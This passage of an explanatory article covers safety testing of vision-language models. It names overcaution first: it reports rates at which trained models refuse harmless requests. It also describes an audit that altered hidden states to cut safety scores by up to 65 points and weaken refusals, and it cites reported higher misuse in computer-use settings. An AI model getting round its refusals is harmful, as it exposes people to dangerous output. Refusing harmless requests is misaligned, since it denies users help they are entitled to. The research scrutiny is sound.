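| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, simple training | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pragma-VL | 61.1 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no extra training | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, simple training | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Pragma-VL | 68.9 | 25.0 |

The simple training's lead is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-VL it is 14 pairs out of 167, which could be chance, and the 1,400 examples were designed for exactly this kind of harm. The difference in refusals of harmless requests is much larger. The researchers conclude only that if a small amount of training can match a large amount on the benchmark, the score can't show how deeply either one changed the model.

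To test that depth in their audit, the researchers changed the models' hidden states as the models ran, without changing the pictures, questions or weights. Safety scores for combined harm fell by up to 65 percentage points, while more than 98 per cent of the outputs remained coherent. The same change also weakened refusals of openly harmful typed requests. Training the models to resist such interventions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

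The audit also found that these models apparently use separate signals to recognise dangerous combinations and to refuse them. Several standard methods could tell dangerous combinations from safe ones almost perfectly by reading the models' hidden states. But when the researchers removed the signals these methods had found, the model either kept refusing or stopped making sense.

This doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues that a verdict read from the final hidden state was no better than the model's answer. They tested models as released, whereas the audit used models just trained to refuse such combinations.

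To cause the 65-point fall, an attacker would need the model's weights, and would then have other ways to remove its refusals. The fall also does not by itself prove that the safety training was superficial, because anybody who can rewrite a network's internal states can probably make it misbehave. The audit would be more useful if it separated durable training from fragile training. The paper says the audit does this, but in the example about the fire, the cheaply and expensively trained models both gave safe advice before the change and recommended the flames after it.

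### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Companies that make commercial models run their own tests before release. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on forbidden requests that combine text and images, and measured how often its replies were safe. It reports that the results were generally better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the hate category got worse, and the change was not statistically significant. OpenAI had run the same image tests on GPT-5.5, so it can track the trend across models.

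OpenAI reports that, on its main set of difficult conversations, Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better in every category. OpenAI chose those conversations because earlier models had handled them poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The image test uses different requests, so comparing the two scores doesn't show whether adding a picture to a given request makes Astra more likely to answer it.

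The section on harmful requests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas and seven languages but gives no separate figure for requests with images. Overall, 94.7 per cent of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt, and 99.5 per cent were harmless with the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. The model refused none of the harmless requests in the first setting and 0.3 per cent in the second. The card's table of contents lists multimodal tests under capabilities, where they measure skills such as reading charts.

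An earlier Anthropic card suggests that the text figures may not apply to images. The Decoder quotes the card, for Claude Opus 4.6, as saying that some kinds of misuse were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations than when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training was "likely less effective in GUI settings". This comparison did not test questions about pictures, and because operating a computer involves taking actions as well as looking at a screen, either could explain the difference.

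Outsiders can't check most of this. They don't have the requests, so they can't tell whether the typed part of OpenAI's image test is enough to show that a request is harmful, as it was in the older public tests. They also can't read the individual replies to see whether they agree with the grading. They can send their own requests to the public service, but that tests the model together with any filters the company runs around it, and they can't tell which of the two caused a refusal. OpenAI's jailbreak tests and Anthropic's tests of harmful requests leave out many of those production safeguards, so an outside result that differs from a company's figure wouldn't show that the figure was wrong.

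A company could settle the main question without publishing any harmful requests. It would need to run the same harmful requests as typed text and in pictures, do the same with matching harmless requests, and report the four rates together.
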